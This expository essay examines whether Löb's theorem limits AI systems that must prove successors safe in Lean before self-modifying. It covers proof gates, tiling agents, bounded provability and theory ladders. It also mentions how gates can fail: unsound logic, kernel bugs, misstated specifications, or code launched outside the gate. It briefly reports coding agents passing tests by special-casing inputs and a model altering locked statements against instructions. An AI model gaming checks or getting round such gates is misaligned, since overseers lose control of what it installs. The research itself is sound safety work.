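# Does Löb's theorem limit an AI that uses a proof assistant to approve its successors?

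## Proof checkers, formal theories and a simple rule for approving successors

A proof assistant, such as Lean, Rocq or HOL Light, is a program that checks proofs of theorems stated in a formal language. The theorems can be about computer programs as well as numbers or geometry. One proposed way to control a self-improving AI system is therefore to let it change its own code or build a successor only when it supplies a proof that doing so is safe and the proof assistant accepts that proof.

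The suggestion runs into Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic that Martin Löb published in 1955. The theorem implies that a consistent theory of ordinary strength cannot prove that all its own proofs are trustworthy. In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff argued that this blocks the most direct way for an agent to approve successors that reason as it does. Whether the obstacle affects a real system built around Lean depends on what that system has to prove about its successors.

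### What the kernel checks

A formal proof is a finite sequence of steps, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier steps by a fixed rule. A machine can always decide whether a given sequence is such a proof, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* makes this part of the definition of a formal system. Finding a proof, however, can take years.

Proof assistants use this difference. A Lean user states a theorem, then writes a mixture of explicit steps and calls to tactics, which are programs that search for the missing steps. A component called the elaborator translates these into a fully explicit proof, and the kernel, a comparatively small piece of code, accepts or rejects it. *Trust*, a guide to what Lean's users rely on, explains that a tactic can be as complicated as its author likes. Users don't have to trust it, because it must still produce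 a proof in the kernel's language, and the kernel will reject that proof if it is invalid.

According to the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, acceptance means only that the theorem follows from the definitions, theorems and axioms in the current file and the files it imports. So a user also has to check the axioms. Lean has a placeholder for missing proofs, "sorry", which it treats as an axiom. A separate command lists every axiom a theorem depends on, including "sorry" if any proof it relies on is unfinished.

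An external checker, a second program that repeats the kernel's work, can also check the finished proof. In *Lean4Lean*, Carneiro (2024) presented one written in Lean itself. It ran 20 to 50% slower than the official kernel and could check all of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics.

Like a tactic, a language model that writes proofs can guess, fail and try again, and its mistakes only waste time. In *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software*, Ye, Ghai and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a working Lean function f and asked for a faster function f′ with a proof that f(x) = f′(x) for every input x. The agents found faster replacements, with proofs, for 156 of 189 reference programs. Most of the gains were modest (the median speedup was about 1.12 times), but some replacements used a different algorithm, such as a table of stored results in place of an exponential recursion.

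The authors wanted proofs because they had found tests unreliable. They cite an audit of programs for graphics processors that found correctness failures in 39.5% of those an optimization harness had accepted. An agent can learn to pass a finite set of tests by treating the tested inputs as special cases, but this doesn't work against a proof that covers every input.

Other groups have had models write longer proofs, or write a program and its proof together. In *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026), Claude Code, a programming agent, wrote the correctness proof for one stage of a compiler while researchers gave high-level guidance and reviewed the result. In *P³* (2026), a model plans a Lean program and its proof together before writing either, which raised the share of solved tasks by 3.3 to 8.3 percentage points in a controlled comparison.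 Models can therefore already do their part of the arrangement for programs of moderate size.

### Theories that describe their own proofs

T stands for a fixed set of axioms and inference rules strong enough to reason about programs and proofs. The usual example is Peano arithmetic (PA), which has a few axioms for zero, successor, addition and multiplication, plus the principle of induction. Lean's logic is a far stronger example.

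PA is only about numbers, but it can express facts about its own proofs because a logician can code every formula and every proof as a number. "The number n codes a proof of φ" is then an arithmetical relation that a machine can check. The statement that such an n exists is written □φ and read "φ is provable in T". For instance, □(2 + 2 = 4) is the statement that T contains a proof of 2 + 2 = 4, which is a claim about proofs, while 2 + 2 = 4 itself is about numbers. □φ also differs from T ⊢ φ, the usual shorthand for the fact, stated from outside T, that T proves φ.

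T is consistent if it proves no contradiction. A theory that proved both "this program halts" and "this program never halts" would be inconsistent. Every statement follows from a contradiction, so that theory would also contain a proof that any given program is safe, and a checker for the theory would have to accept it. If ⊥ stands for a fixed absurdity such as 0 = 1, T can express its own consistency as ¬□⊥.

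Soundness is the stronger requirement that everything T proves is true. If a sound theory proves that a program halts, the program halts. One can claim soundness for every statement of T or only for some class of statements, such as those saying that a particular program halts.

The reflection schema is the attempt to express soundness within T. It is the family of statements

□φ → φ,

one for each φ. A typical member is "if T proves that this program halts, then it halts". Consistency is the member with ⊥ in place of φ, since □⊥ → ⊥ is only another way of writing ¬□⊥.

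Both relevant theorems limit what T can prove in this family. They apply to any T whose axioms a machine can recognise and whose □ meets three conditions, given in the lecture notes *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness*. First, if T proves φ, then T proves □φ. Second, T proves that whenever φ → ψ and φ are both provable, ψ is provable. Third, T proves □φ → □□φ. PA meets all three, as do the stronger theories in ordinary mathematical use.

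Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that such a theory, if consistent, does not prove its own consistency:

if T is consistent, then T ⊬ ¬□⊥.

Löb's theorem covers the whole schema. If T proves "if φ is provable, then φ", then T already proves φ:

if T ⊢ □φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ.

Löb was answering a question Leon Henkin had raised in 1952 about sentences that assert their own provability, and the answer was a surprise. Everything PA proves about the natural numbers is true, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, PA can prove □φ → φ only in the trivial case where it already proves φ. More generally, if T does not prove a statement, T also cannot prove that the statement is true if T proves it. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case in which φ is ⊥. The next section gives the proof of Löb's theorem.

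The theorems concern what T proves, and they don't rule out establishing T's soundness by other means, such as a proof in a stronger theory. Even if T proved its own consistency, a sceptic would learn nothing from the proof, because an inconsistent theory proves every statement, including its own consistency.

Gödel's theorem also shows why a gate, the procedure that decides whether to install a proposed change, needs more than a consistent theory. If PA is consistent, it stays consistent when we add the false axiom that PA proves 0 = 1. Otherwise PA would refute that axiom and so prove its own consistency, which the theorem rules out. But the enlarged theory proves some false claims about programs. For example, a program that searches through all PA proofs until it finds one of 0 = 1 will run forever, yet the enlarged theory proves that it halts. A gate working in that theory could prove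 that a component always returns an answer and install it, only for the component to hang, and no contradiction would ever reveal the error.

### The chocolate puzzle

The example for the rest of the discussion comes from *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem*, a forum post by a writer who signs as cousin_it. "Tiling" is the property of a design that it approves successors of its own design, without limit. The puzzle strips the problem down to a program X that receives one of two questions:

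- Would you like some chocolate?
- Here is the source code of another program, Y. Do you accept it as your successor?

X should take the chocolate. X should also accept a wide range of successors, because the point of having successors is that they may be better. But X must never start a chain of successors in which one turns down the chocolate. If X accepts Y, Y accepts Z, and Z turns it down, then X has failed, even though X and Y both took it. X therefore has to judge how Y judges others.

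The natural definition of a good program is one that takes the chocolate and accepts only good successors, but this uses the word "good" in defining it. *Working through a small tiling result*, a post of May 2025 that adapts the puzzle, removes the circle by speaking of finite chains:

Good(X) means that in every finite chain of programs starting with X, in which each program accepts the next, every program takes the chocolate.

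The two definitions are equivalent because a bad program at any depth is at the end of some finite chain. cousin_it also lets X consult an oracle that correctly determines whether PA proves a given statement, so that limits on computing power don't affect the argument.

Good programs are easy to write. One takes the chocolate and refuses every successor, so it can never improve. Another accepts Y only when Y's source code is identical to its own. That one does accept itself, but renaming a single variable in Y is enough for a refusal. A more useful program follows a simple rule:

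take the chocolate, and accept Y exactly when T proves Good(Y).

Call this program X. If T is sound, then X is good. X itself takes the chocolate. In any longer chain, the next program is some Y that X accepted, so T proves Good(Y). Since T is sound, Good(Y) is true, and every program after X in the chain also takes the chocolate. The rule also looks general, because it accepts programs that have nothing in common with X as long as a proof exists.

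That argument relied on the soundness of T and took place outside T. If X receives a copy of its own source code, the rule requires a proof of Good(X) inside T, where soundness can't be assumed. Because of Löb's theorem, X rejects the copy even though it is safe. That might be acceptable in a single program, but a system meant to improve itself over many generations will almost certainly need successors that use the same rule.

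In the practical case, a learned model proposes new code B for an agent and searches for a Lean proof that B and every later version B installs have some safety property. The gate passes any proof the model finds to Lean's kernel and installs B if the kernel accepts the proof. Having the safety property corresponds to taking the chocolate, and installing new code corresponds to accepting a successor. Nothing corresponds to the oracle, so the gate can act only on proofs the model has found. It therefore installs fewer programs than the puzzle's rule would allow, but never one that the rule would refuse.

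Parts of this arrangement exist. *ProofPatch* (2026) describes a tool for reviewing Lean files in which a language model submits a revised file and a gate checks it against a list of locked statements and permitted axioms. If the model alters a locked statement despite instructions not to, the gate rejects the file and returns a report, and the model tries again. Ye and colleagues' optimizer is a similar gate for single functions. Neither requires a proof about what the new code will later approve, and that requirement is what makes the puzzle hard.

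*Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to self-modification, since it describes an agent that rewrites its own prompts, tools and working methods. Lean verifies the agent's mathematical proofs, but nobody proves anything about the rewritten agent, which only has to run and return output in the right format before it is evaluated.

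### Three separate questions about a checker

A gate can follow its rule exactly and still install a harmful successor for any of three reasons. The logic may be unsound, so that a false statement has a correct proof. The kernel's code may implement the logic incorrectly and accept something that isn't a proof. Or the proof may be correct, but the statement may not mean what its author intended.

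A kernel cannot check whether a formal statement means what it was intended to mean. *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), which reports formalizing results about system identification with an AI assistant, states that "the kernel only checks proofs, not statements." Its authors therefore compared the formal statements with the original results themselves. A reader could easily misread the compiler proof mentioned above, because its correctness theorem covers only source programs that terminate. Ye and colleagues avoid most of this problem by using the old program as the specification for the new one. That works when the new program should do exactly what the old one did, only faster. If an agent is supposed to behave better than its predecessor, somebody has to write a specification of "better".

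Making sure the code implements the logic is ordinary software engineering with unusually high stakes. Carneiro reports that nobody found a soundness bug in the Lean 3 kernel over its release history. Lean 4 extended the kernel, largely for speed, and has had some soundness bugs. External checkers help because a false proof has to get past every one of them, but they don't protect against a flaw in the logic they all share. If the gate installs compiled code, the compiler must also be trusted, since a Lean proof is about the source program and the machine runs the compiler's output.

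The Lean Language Reference classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious. For high-risk uses, it recommends a tool called comparator, which builds the submitted proof in a sandbox and checks that the theorem matches a trusted copy of the statement. Even then, according to the reference, one must still assume that the logic is sound, that the kernel implements it, that comparator and its sandbox work, and that the trusted copy contains no human error.

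Löb's theorem limits T's ability to prove that T is sound, which is a problem for an approval scheme only if the scheme needs such a proof. The theorem gives no reason to suspect that Lean's logic is unsound. Bugs and badly chosen specifications are dangerous, but the theorem has no bearing on them.

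## When approving a successor requires trust in unseen proofs

Löb's theorem prevents the chocolate program from approving a copy of itself. The theorem's proof is ten lines long, and counting the work each step requires also shows what changes when a checker has a time limit.

### A proof of Löb's theorem

The proof uses the three conditions on □ given earlier and one further fact. For any statement φ there is a sentence L such that

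T ⊢ L ↔ (□L → φ).

In words, L is "if this sentence is provable, then φ". This self-reference comes from ordinary computation, as *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) shows for a more general case. Putting a formula's own code number into the formula is a mechanical operation that T can describe. Let β(x) be the formula "if T proves the result of putting the number x into the formula numbered x, then φ". Let b be the code number of β, and let L be β(b). L is then "if T proves the result of putting b into formula b, then φ". Since formula b is β, that result is β(b), which is L itself.

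Now assume that T ⊢ □φ → φ.

1. T ⊢ L → (□L → φ). This is half of the equivalence above.
2. T ⊢ □(L → (□L → φ)). Whatever T proves, it proves to be provable.
3. T ⊢ □L → □(□L → φ). If an implication and its first part are both provable, so is its second part.
4. T ⊢ □L → (□□L → □φ). The same condition again.
5. T ⊢ □L → □□L. This is the third condition.
6. T ⊢ □L → □φ. From lines 4 and 5.
7. T ⊢ □L → φ. From line 6 and the assumption.
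8. T ⊢ L. Line 7 is the right-hand side of the equivalence.
9. T ⊢ □L. From line 8, by the first condition.
10. T ⊢ φ. From lines 7 and 9.

Lines 1 to 6 hold for any φ, including false ones. The proof uses the assumption only at line 7, to replace "φ is provable" with φ. Three more lines complete the proof of φ.

Critch illustrates the result with the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about prime numbers. Suppose T could prove the seemingly obvious claim that the hypothesis is true if T proves it. T would then also prove the hypothesis itself, without any work on prime numbers and even if the hypothesis were false.

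### A parent that cannot vouch for its child

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff consider a parent agent A1 deciding whether to build a child A0. Both agents reason in T and perform an action only after finding a T-proof that it is safe. Let Safe(b) mean that if an agent performs action b, either the goal comes about or nothing important happens.

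Building A0 is one of the actions open to A1, so A1 needs a proof that building A0 is safe, and that depends on what A0 would go on to do. A1 can read A0's code, and from the code it can prove in T that

for every action b, if A0 performs b, then □Safe(b).

But it needs to prove that

for every action b, if A0 performs b, then Safe(b).

The missing step is □Safe(b) → Safe(b) for every action b that A0 might take. By Löb's theorem, T proves this only for the actions it already proves safe. If A0 handed over one of its proofs, A1 would accept it, since the two agents use the same axioms and rules. But A1 can't conclude in advance that whatever A0 proves will be true.

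A1 could avoid the problem by working out exactly which actions A0 will take and proving each one safe. But a parent builds a child because the child may find plans and proofs the parent hasn't found. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore require the parent to reason about the child's actions only in general terms, which they call the Vingean principle. A parent with a stronger theory than its child's could also trust the child's proofs, but each generation would then have a weaker theory than the last.

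Löb's theorem blocks one way of proving a successor safe, but there may be others. Suppose the successor, A0, can only switch a lamp on and off. A1 can then prove all of A0's actions safe without considering how A0 chooses them. The obstacle arises when a successor could do harm and is safe only because it reasons well.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff presented this difficulty as a problem with the most straightforward way of formalizing self-modification. They did not claim that it will block AI, and their paper offers technical ways around it. A year later, Soares (2014) reported in *Tiling agents in causal graphs* that he and Benja Fallenstein had shown how certain proof-based agents can tile if they can prove some basic facts about their environment. The next section examines such constructions.

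### Why the chocolate program refuses itself

In the A1 and A0 story, the child acts only if it has a proof. The chocolate program, called Bot here, accepts a successor if and only if a proof exists, so the failure can be stated exactly.

Bot takes the chocolate, so it is good exactly when it accepts only good successors. Replacing "Bot accepts Y" by □Good(Y) gives

T ⊢ Good(Bot) ↔ for every Y, (□Good(Y) → Good(Y)).

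Proving Bot good therefore means proving the reflection schema for every statement of the form Good(Y).

Following *Working through a small tiling result*, take for Y a program R that turns down the chocolate. T can prove that R is not good simply by following R's code to its answer. So within T the statement Good(R) is equivalent to the absurdity ⊥, and □Good(R) is equivalent to □⊥. The instance of the schema for R then becomes

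□⊥ → ⊥,

which is the statement that T is consistent. If T proved Good(Bot), it would prove its own consistency, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem T would be inconsistent. A consistent T has no proof of Good(Bot), and Bot refuses its own copy.

The trouble arises even with R, which is about the simplest bad program there is, so it doesn't come from the difficulty of analysing clever successors. As long as T is consistent, Bot will never accept R. But T can't prove that Bot will never accept R, because T would have to prove that it contains no proof of Good(R), and it would contain one if it were inconsistent.

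Better proof search doesn't help either. If T is Lean's logic, Good(Bot) has no Lean proof, so even a language model that could find every Lean proof would not find one for it. The same is true of any program that T can prove follows Bot's rule, even if its code is different.

### Three kinds of gate

Whether a system can prove that a successor as capable as itself is safe depends heavily on the statement the gate requires. Bot requires a proof that covers the successor's conduct and every approval the successor will ever give. A gate can require less, so Bot's difficulty does not show that verifying successors is hopeless.

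**A fixed gate that checks conduct.** Suppose an operator runs pumps with learned software that rewrites itself. The gate is a separate program that no approved change may alter. Its specification requires that the commanded pressure stay below a limit for every sensor reading and that the software never interfere with the gate. Let Conduct(B) be the statement that software B meets both requirements. The gate installs B exactly when it receives a T-proof of Conduct(B) that the kernel accepts.

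Conduct(B) is a statement about B's outputs and doesn't mention proofs or later versions. If B is a copy of the running software, the proof for the original also works for B. If B contains a better planner or its own theorem prover, approving it requires a proof that the pressure still stays below the limit, but not a proof that the planner's reasoning is sound.

The operator can show that the whole chain of versions B₀, B₁, B₂ and so on is safe, meaning that for each n, Bₙ meets its specification and the gate is intact while Bₙ runs.

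- Engineers establish the claim for B₀ before they switch the system on.
- Suppose the claim holds for Bₙ. The gate is then intact when Bₙ proposes a successor, so it installs Bₙ₊₁ only after receiving a T-proof of Conduct(Bₙ₊₁). If T is sound, Conduct(Bₙ₊₁) is true, which means that Bₙ₊₁ keeps the pressure below the limit and leaves the gate alone. The claim therefore holds for Bₙ₊₁.

The induction uses the soundness of T at every step, but the engineers assume this from outside T, so the gate never has to prove it. *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* uses the same kind of argument for the safety of a different acceptance rule, repeating the condition "as long as PA is sound" from one generation to the next.

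A fixed gate can even handle successors that act on proofs, as A0 does. It can require a proof that B performs only actions that T proves safe, rather than a proof that all B's actions are safe. T can prove this from B's code, just as A1 could. Engineers who believe that T is sound can then infer for themselves that B's actions are safe.

Under this arrangement, the system can't give itself a faster kernel, new axioms or a better specification, because these are all part of the gate. The specification also has to work one version at a time. "The tank never overflows" covers the plant's whole history, so engineers would have to turn it into a condition that each version can preserve, such as "if the level is below the mark when this version starts, it stays below the mark".

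A fixed gate avoids the logical problem only if the engineers also make it the only way for new code to start running. If B could write a program and launch it on another computer, launching it would be part of B's conduct, and a proof of Conduct(B) would have to cover what the new program might do. If B chose which programs to launch by looking for safety proofs, A1's problem would arise again.

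**A replaceable gate.** Suppose the operator also wants the system to improve its gate. A proposed change may now include a new gate H, and the current gate asks for a proof that H will approve only good successors:

for every Y, if H approves Y, then Good(Y).

If H approves programs based on T-proofs, as the current gate does, this is the reflection schema for statements of the form Good(Y), which T can't prove. The current gate would therefore reject even a version of itself with a single variable renamed.

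Some new gates would pass. T can prove the required statement if H approves nothing, if H approves only programs from a finite list that T has already proved good, or if H uses a weaker theory whose soundness T can establish, as Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory can for PA. All of these gates approve less than the current one could, so the system can only narrow what it will approve. The next section discusses a repair that requires only that H approve nothing the current gate would refuse.

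So far, the gate has always received a complete proof. A large prover on another machine might instead report that φ has a proof in T without sending the proof. T can establish much more with an actual proof than with a report that one exists, even though the two look almost equivalent.

Let Proof(p, φ) be the relation "the number p codes a T-proof of φ". For each particular number p,

T ⊢ Proof(p, φ) → φ.

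For each number p, T can prove the implication "if p codes a proof of φ, then φ". If p does code a proof of φ, T proves φ and therefore the implication. If p doesn't, T can confirm this by calculation, and so proves the implication because its first half is false. But T can prove the single statement "if some p codes a proof of φ, then φ", which is □φ → φ, only if it already proves φ.

An agent that receives the proof p can check it and conclude φ without relying on the machine that found it, whereas an agent that receives only a verdict can at best conclude □φ. If the verdict is correct, the agent could eventually find a proof by searching through all possible proofs, but the search might outlast the agent. The designers could instead decide from outside T that a verdict is good enough. They would then be relying on both the soundness of T and the machine that gave the verdict.

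Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also wanted an agent to regard itself as part of the world and give no special status to reasoning that happens inside it. If a reliable prover elsewhere in the environment has proved φ, the agent should treat φ like one of its own theorems. A T-based agent doesn't do this, because it can conclude φ from its own proof but only □φ from an equally good proof on another machine.

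This seems a reasonable demand on an ideal reasoner. An engineer can usually do without it, since a gate can be built to accept only proofs, not verdicts, which is how people already use Lean with language models. But requiring proofs doesn't solve the problem for the replaceable gate, because A0 is also an outside prover, and its proofs don't exist yet when A1 has to decide. A1 could require A0 to submit every future proof for checking before acting on it, but A1 would then be a fixed gate.

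### Checkers with a length limit

Löb's theorem is about proofs of any length, but a real checker has limited time and memory, so the theorem may not apply to real checkers at all. An agent that will never read a proof longer than N characters only needs to trust proofs of up to N characters. Critch writes □ₙφ for "T proves φ in at most n characters". He counts characters rather than lines because a three-line proof is useless if its first line is too long to fit on any physical computer.

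Let Bot_N be the program that takes the chocolate and accepts Y exactly when T has a proof of Good(Y) with at most N characters. For any fixed N, T proves Good(Bot_N). Only finitely many strings have at most N characters, so the proof can handle each one separately. If a string is a proof of Good(Y) for some Y, T proves Good(Y) by that same proof. Otherwise, a calculation in T shows that the string is not such a proof. Together, these cases prove in T that every program Bot_N accepts is good.

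The objection is therefore correct for a fixed limit, but this proof is extremely long. With an alphabet of 100 characters and a limit of 1,000 characters, it has to consider about 10²⁰⁰⁰ strings. Bot_N can't use a proof so far over its limit to accept its own copy, so it would need a much shorter one.

Logicians have studied a closely related problem: how long a proof in T must be to show that T contains no contradiction of length n. A proof of Good(Bot_N) would give such a proof for n up to nearly N. If T had a contradiction of that length, a few extra lines would turn it into a proof that the chocolate-refusing program R is good, and Bot_N would accept R.

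According to Pudlák's *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (2016), Harvey Friedman raised the question in 1979. Friedman showed that the shortest proof has at least n^ε characters, for some ε > 0 that depends on T, and asked whether its length is bounded by a polynomial in n. Pudlák proved that it is for a wide class of theories, including PA and Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory.

The proof of the lower bound adapts Gödel's argument. It uses a sentence that amounts to "This sentence has no T-proof of length n or less". The sentence is true, so any T-proof of it must be longer than n. A short argument derives it from the claim that T has no proof of a contradiction up to about length n, so a T-proof of that claim can't be very short either.

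The upper bound depends on defining truth for only some of T's sentences. The usual way to prove a theory consistent is to define truth for all its sentences and then show that every line of every proof is true. T can't define truth for all of its own sentences, but it can for the formulas in a proof of n characters, because their complexity is limited.

Pudlák gives tighter bounds for proof systems that let a user name an object once its existence is known. In these systems, the shortest proof that no contradiction can be derived in n characters or fewer has at least about n/(log n)² characters. If the theory has finitely many axioms and can code sequences, a constant times n characters is enough. So the proof has to be very roughly as long as the longest proofs it covers.

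Under these bounds, a proof of limited self-trust can be far shorter than an exhaustive check, but it remains unclear whether Bot_N can accept a copy of itself. The shortest proof of Good(Bot_N) might fit within N characters or be longer than that by some factor. If it is too long, a parent can approve only children with smaller limits than its own, so the chain of approvals eventually stops.

### One proof for every limit

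A designer would normally make the limit a setting, k, and want one theorem to cover every value of k, so that later versions could raise the limit without a new proof. But any contradiction in T would have some finite length, so a proof in T that Bot_k is good for every k would rule out contradictions of every length. That would again be a proof in T of T's consistency, so the original obstacle returns in full.

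Critch's theorem extends this to statements that themselves vary with k. Let p(k) be such a statement, and let f(k) be a length limit that grows fast enough. If

T ⊢ for every k, (□_f(k) p(k) → p(k)),

then there is some number K such that

T ⊢ for every k > K, p(k).

The proof follows the ten lines given above, but each step now adds characters to a total that must stay within a limit. A sentence ψ(k) replaces L and is equivalent to "if ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters, then p(k)", where g is a limit smaller than f. Joining a proof of an implication to a proof of its first part adds a constant number of characters. Applying a general theorem to a particular k adds about log k characters, the number needed to write k. The step from "a proof of length a exists" to "T proves that a proof of length a exists" multiplies or otherwise increases the length by an amount that depends on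 how the system codes proofs. When k is large enough, the total stays below f(k), and the assumption about p(k) applies as it did at line 7. When k is small, the total may exceed f(k), so the conclusion starts only at K.

Critch expects the expansion in the coding step to be at most proportional in a well-designed prover. If so, f only has to grow faster than log k, and general self-trust fails even for checkers whose limit is barely longer than the setting that specifies it.

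T thus proves every instance of the trust statement but not the generalization. *Reflection principles, propositional proof systems, and theories* (2020) describes an efficient algorithm that can write down, for each n, a T-proof that T has no contradiction of length n or less. Even a very weak theory of arithmetic can prove that the algorithm always succeeds, so T can prove "for every n, T proves that there is no contradiction up to length n". Unless T is inconsistent, it still can't prove "for every n, there is no contradiction up to length n". A designer could ship the algorithm with a gate and produce a consistency proof for each new limit, but couldn't replace all those proofs with a single proof in T.

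### When Löb's theorem helps

Critch developed his theorem for a different purpose, for which Löb's theorem is an advantage. He studied the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Critch's players are programs that read each other's source code. One of them, FairBot_k, cooperates if it finds a proof, at most k characters long, that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects.

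FairBot_k cooperates with a copy of itself once k is large enough, although it might seem that each would wait for the other until both searches ran out. Critch reports that the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists he asked all answered wrongly at first or gave an invalid argument. Let p(k) be the statement that FairBot_k cooperates with its copy. If p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, FairBot_k will find it and cooperate, so p(k) will be true. T can prove this for every k from the program's code, and the bounded theorem then gives p(k) for all large k.

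*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) describes this work as a solution to the Löbian obstacle that "leans into Löb", but that overstates how much it helps with approving successors. "If it is provable that FairBot cooperates, then FairBot cooperates" is itself provable because FairBot's code makes it cooperate when it finds such a proof. When Bot considers the program R, however, a proof that R is good would not cause R to take the chocolate, so the same argument can't show in T that R is good if it is provably good.

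In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) specified a concrete proof system for programs with length-limited proof search and formalized their framework in Lean 4. They assume throughout that the proof system is sound, which lets them treat a successful search as a guarantee about the opponent's behaviour. Like the pump operator's engineers, they make this assumption from outside the system in which the programs search.

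### Successors with stronger axioms

The polynomial bound applies when parent and child use the same theory. A self-improving system might also add axioms, and then even limited trust may require much longer proofs. For example, the child might use T plus the axiom that T is consistent. *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (2017) reports Pudlák's conjecture that T has no polynomial-length proofs that this stronger theory is free of contradictions with proofs of length up to n. Pudlák thinks the conjecture must be extremely difficult to prove, because a proof would also show that P ≠ NP, a famous open problem in the theory of computation.

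Even if the conjecture holds, some new axioms need only short consistency proofs. Pudlák includes an unpublished theorem by Pavel Hrubeš about a theory S that has finitely many axioms and can code sequences. For any theory T that extends S, there is a true statement φ that T can't prove, but for which S can prove that S together with φ has no contradiction up to length n. The length of these proofs is polynomial in n.

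The algorithm that produces consistency proofs for T has no full counterpart for the stronger theory, T plus its consistency axiom, either. *Reflection principles, propositional proof systems, and theories* shows that a program can still produce, for each length n, a T-proof that the stronger theory has no contradiction up to that length. But the stronger theory can't prove that this program always succeeds. If it could, it would prove its own consistency, because it already proves that statements of this kind are true whenever T proves them.

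*The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) considers how useful such limited proofs would be to an imaginary doubter named Ulphia. She regards "PA is consistent" as meaningless and cares only whether PA has a contradiction of some feasible length. She also accepts only proofs in a system weaker than PA. If the conjectured lower bounds are right, any proof she accepts would rule out only contradictions much shorter than the proof itself. A parent in Ulphia's position, asked to approve a child with a much stronger theory, could use all its resources on a consistency proof and still know nothing about the longer proofs on which the child would act.

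## Logical constructions that let a system approve its own kind

Bot refuses to approve a copy of itself because T can't prove that T's proofs of safety are correct. Since 2012, several people have proposed ways around this that let a system replace its own gate without limiting the length of proofs. Some change the axioms each generation uses, while others keep the axioms and change the condition a successor has to satisfy.

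Every proposal that a gate could use needs a theory that can describe its own proofs, as PA does with code numbers. A gate built on Lean would therefore need a definition, written in Lean, of what counts as a Lean proof. Without one, nobody could state the axioms and theorems below in Lean.

### A ladder of stronger theories

T can't prove itself sound, but a stronger theory can do it. Let T+1 be T with T's reflection schema added as axioms:

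if T proves φ, then φ.

T+2 adds the same axioms about T+1, and so on. The statement φ may contain a variable, so a single axiom can cover Good(Y) for every program Y. Löb's theorem isn't an obstacle, because no theory in the sequence has axioms about its own proofs. If T is sound, the new axioms of T+1 are true, so T+1 is sound too, and the same argument applies to each later theory.

*An angle of attack on Open Problem #1* (Fallenstein, 2012) shows where agents that use this ladder fail. Three such agents are the programs A2, A1 and A0. Each takes the chocolate, and each accepts Y if its own theory (T+2, T+1 and T respectively) proves Good(Y).

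- A2 receives the code of A1. From the code, T+2 proves that A1 accepts Y only if T+1 proves Good(Y). By the axioms of T+2, Good(Y) is then true. So A1 accepts only good programs, and A2 accepts A1.
- A1 receives the code of A0 and accepts it by the same reasoning, one level down.
- A0 receives a copy of itself. T has no axioms about the truth of T's proofs, so A0 refuses.

A0 can still accept simple successors, such as a program that takes the chocolate and rejects every proposed successor. But A0 is the last program in the line that judges its successors by general proof.

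A designer could start at T+1,000,000 and have a million generations, which may be more than any real system would use. Each successor would have slightly weaker mathematics than its parent, but a proof that a pump stays below its pressure limit is unlikely to need the lost strength. The scheme is unsatisfying as a theory of self-improvement, because a system's mathematics must weaken even as its other abilities improve, but it may be good enough for an engineer who plans a fixed number of upgrades.

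Adding infinitely many levels doesn't remove the limit. Let T+ω contain the axioms of every T+n. An agent using T+ω can approve a child that uses any particular T+n, but not one that uses T+ω itself. Once the agent has chosen n, each later generation must use a lower level than the one before. Logicians can define levels above ω, but every descending sequence of levels is finite, however high it starts.

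A Lean gate would need a numbered set of extra axioms and a counter, and it would have to accept only successors whose number was lower than its own. Lean's universes already provide a similar hierarchy, described in the section on the strength of Lean's logic.

### Theories that descend forever

The chain of successors would never have to stop if there were an endless sequence of theories D₀, D₁, D₂ and so on, all containing PA, in which each Dₙ had axioms stating that whatever Dₙ₊₁ proves is true. An agent using D₀ could approve one using D₁, which could approve one using D₂.

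Löb's theorem gives a short proof that every theory on such a list is inconsistent. Let σ be the statement "every Dₙ is inconsistent", and suppose that PA proves σ. Each Dₙ contains PA, so it proves σ, and therefore proves that Dₙ₊₁ is inconsistent. But Dₙ also proves that Dₙ₊₁ is consistent. So every Dₙ is inconsistent, which is σ. PA can carry out this argument, so PA proves "if PA proves σ, then σ". By Löb's theorem, PA proves σ, and since PA is sound, σ is true.

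Herreshoff found a way to repair the list by adding a condition. It uses Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (ZF), whose proofs can be coded as numbers like those of PA. The axioms of Dₙ become:

if n does not encode a contradiction in ZF, and Dₙ₊₁ proves φ, then φ.

If ZF is consistent, as nearly all mathematicians believe, no number encodes a contradiction in it. For any particular n, PA can prove this by checking n. Dₙ therefore still proves "if Dₙ₊₁ proves φ, then φ" unconditionally, so an agent using Dₙ can approve one using Dₙ₊₁, for every n. The construction comes from research reported in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Lobian Obstacle*. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff refined that research with Mihaly Barasz and Paul Christiano at a workshop in November 2012.

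To see why the repaired theories are consistent, suppose ZF contained a contradiction, and let m be the smallest number that encodes one. The condition in the axioms of Dₘ is then false, so those axioms are trivially true and Dₘ is sound. The axioms of Dₘ₋₁ state that whatever Dₘ proves is true, which is correct, so Dₘ₋₁ is sound as well. Repeating this step down the list shows that D₀ is sound.

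ZF can carry out this argument, so ZF plus the axiom "ZF is inconsistent" proves that D₀ is consistent. The added axiom is very probably false, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem the enlarged theory is consistent as long as ZF is. If D₀ proved a contradiction, the enlarged theory could verify that proof and would contradict itself. So D₀ is consistent, and the same argument applies to every other Dₙ.

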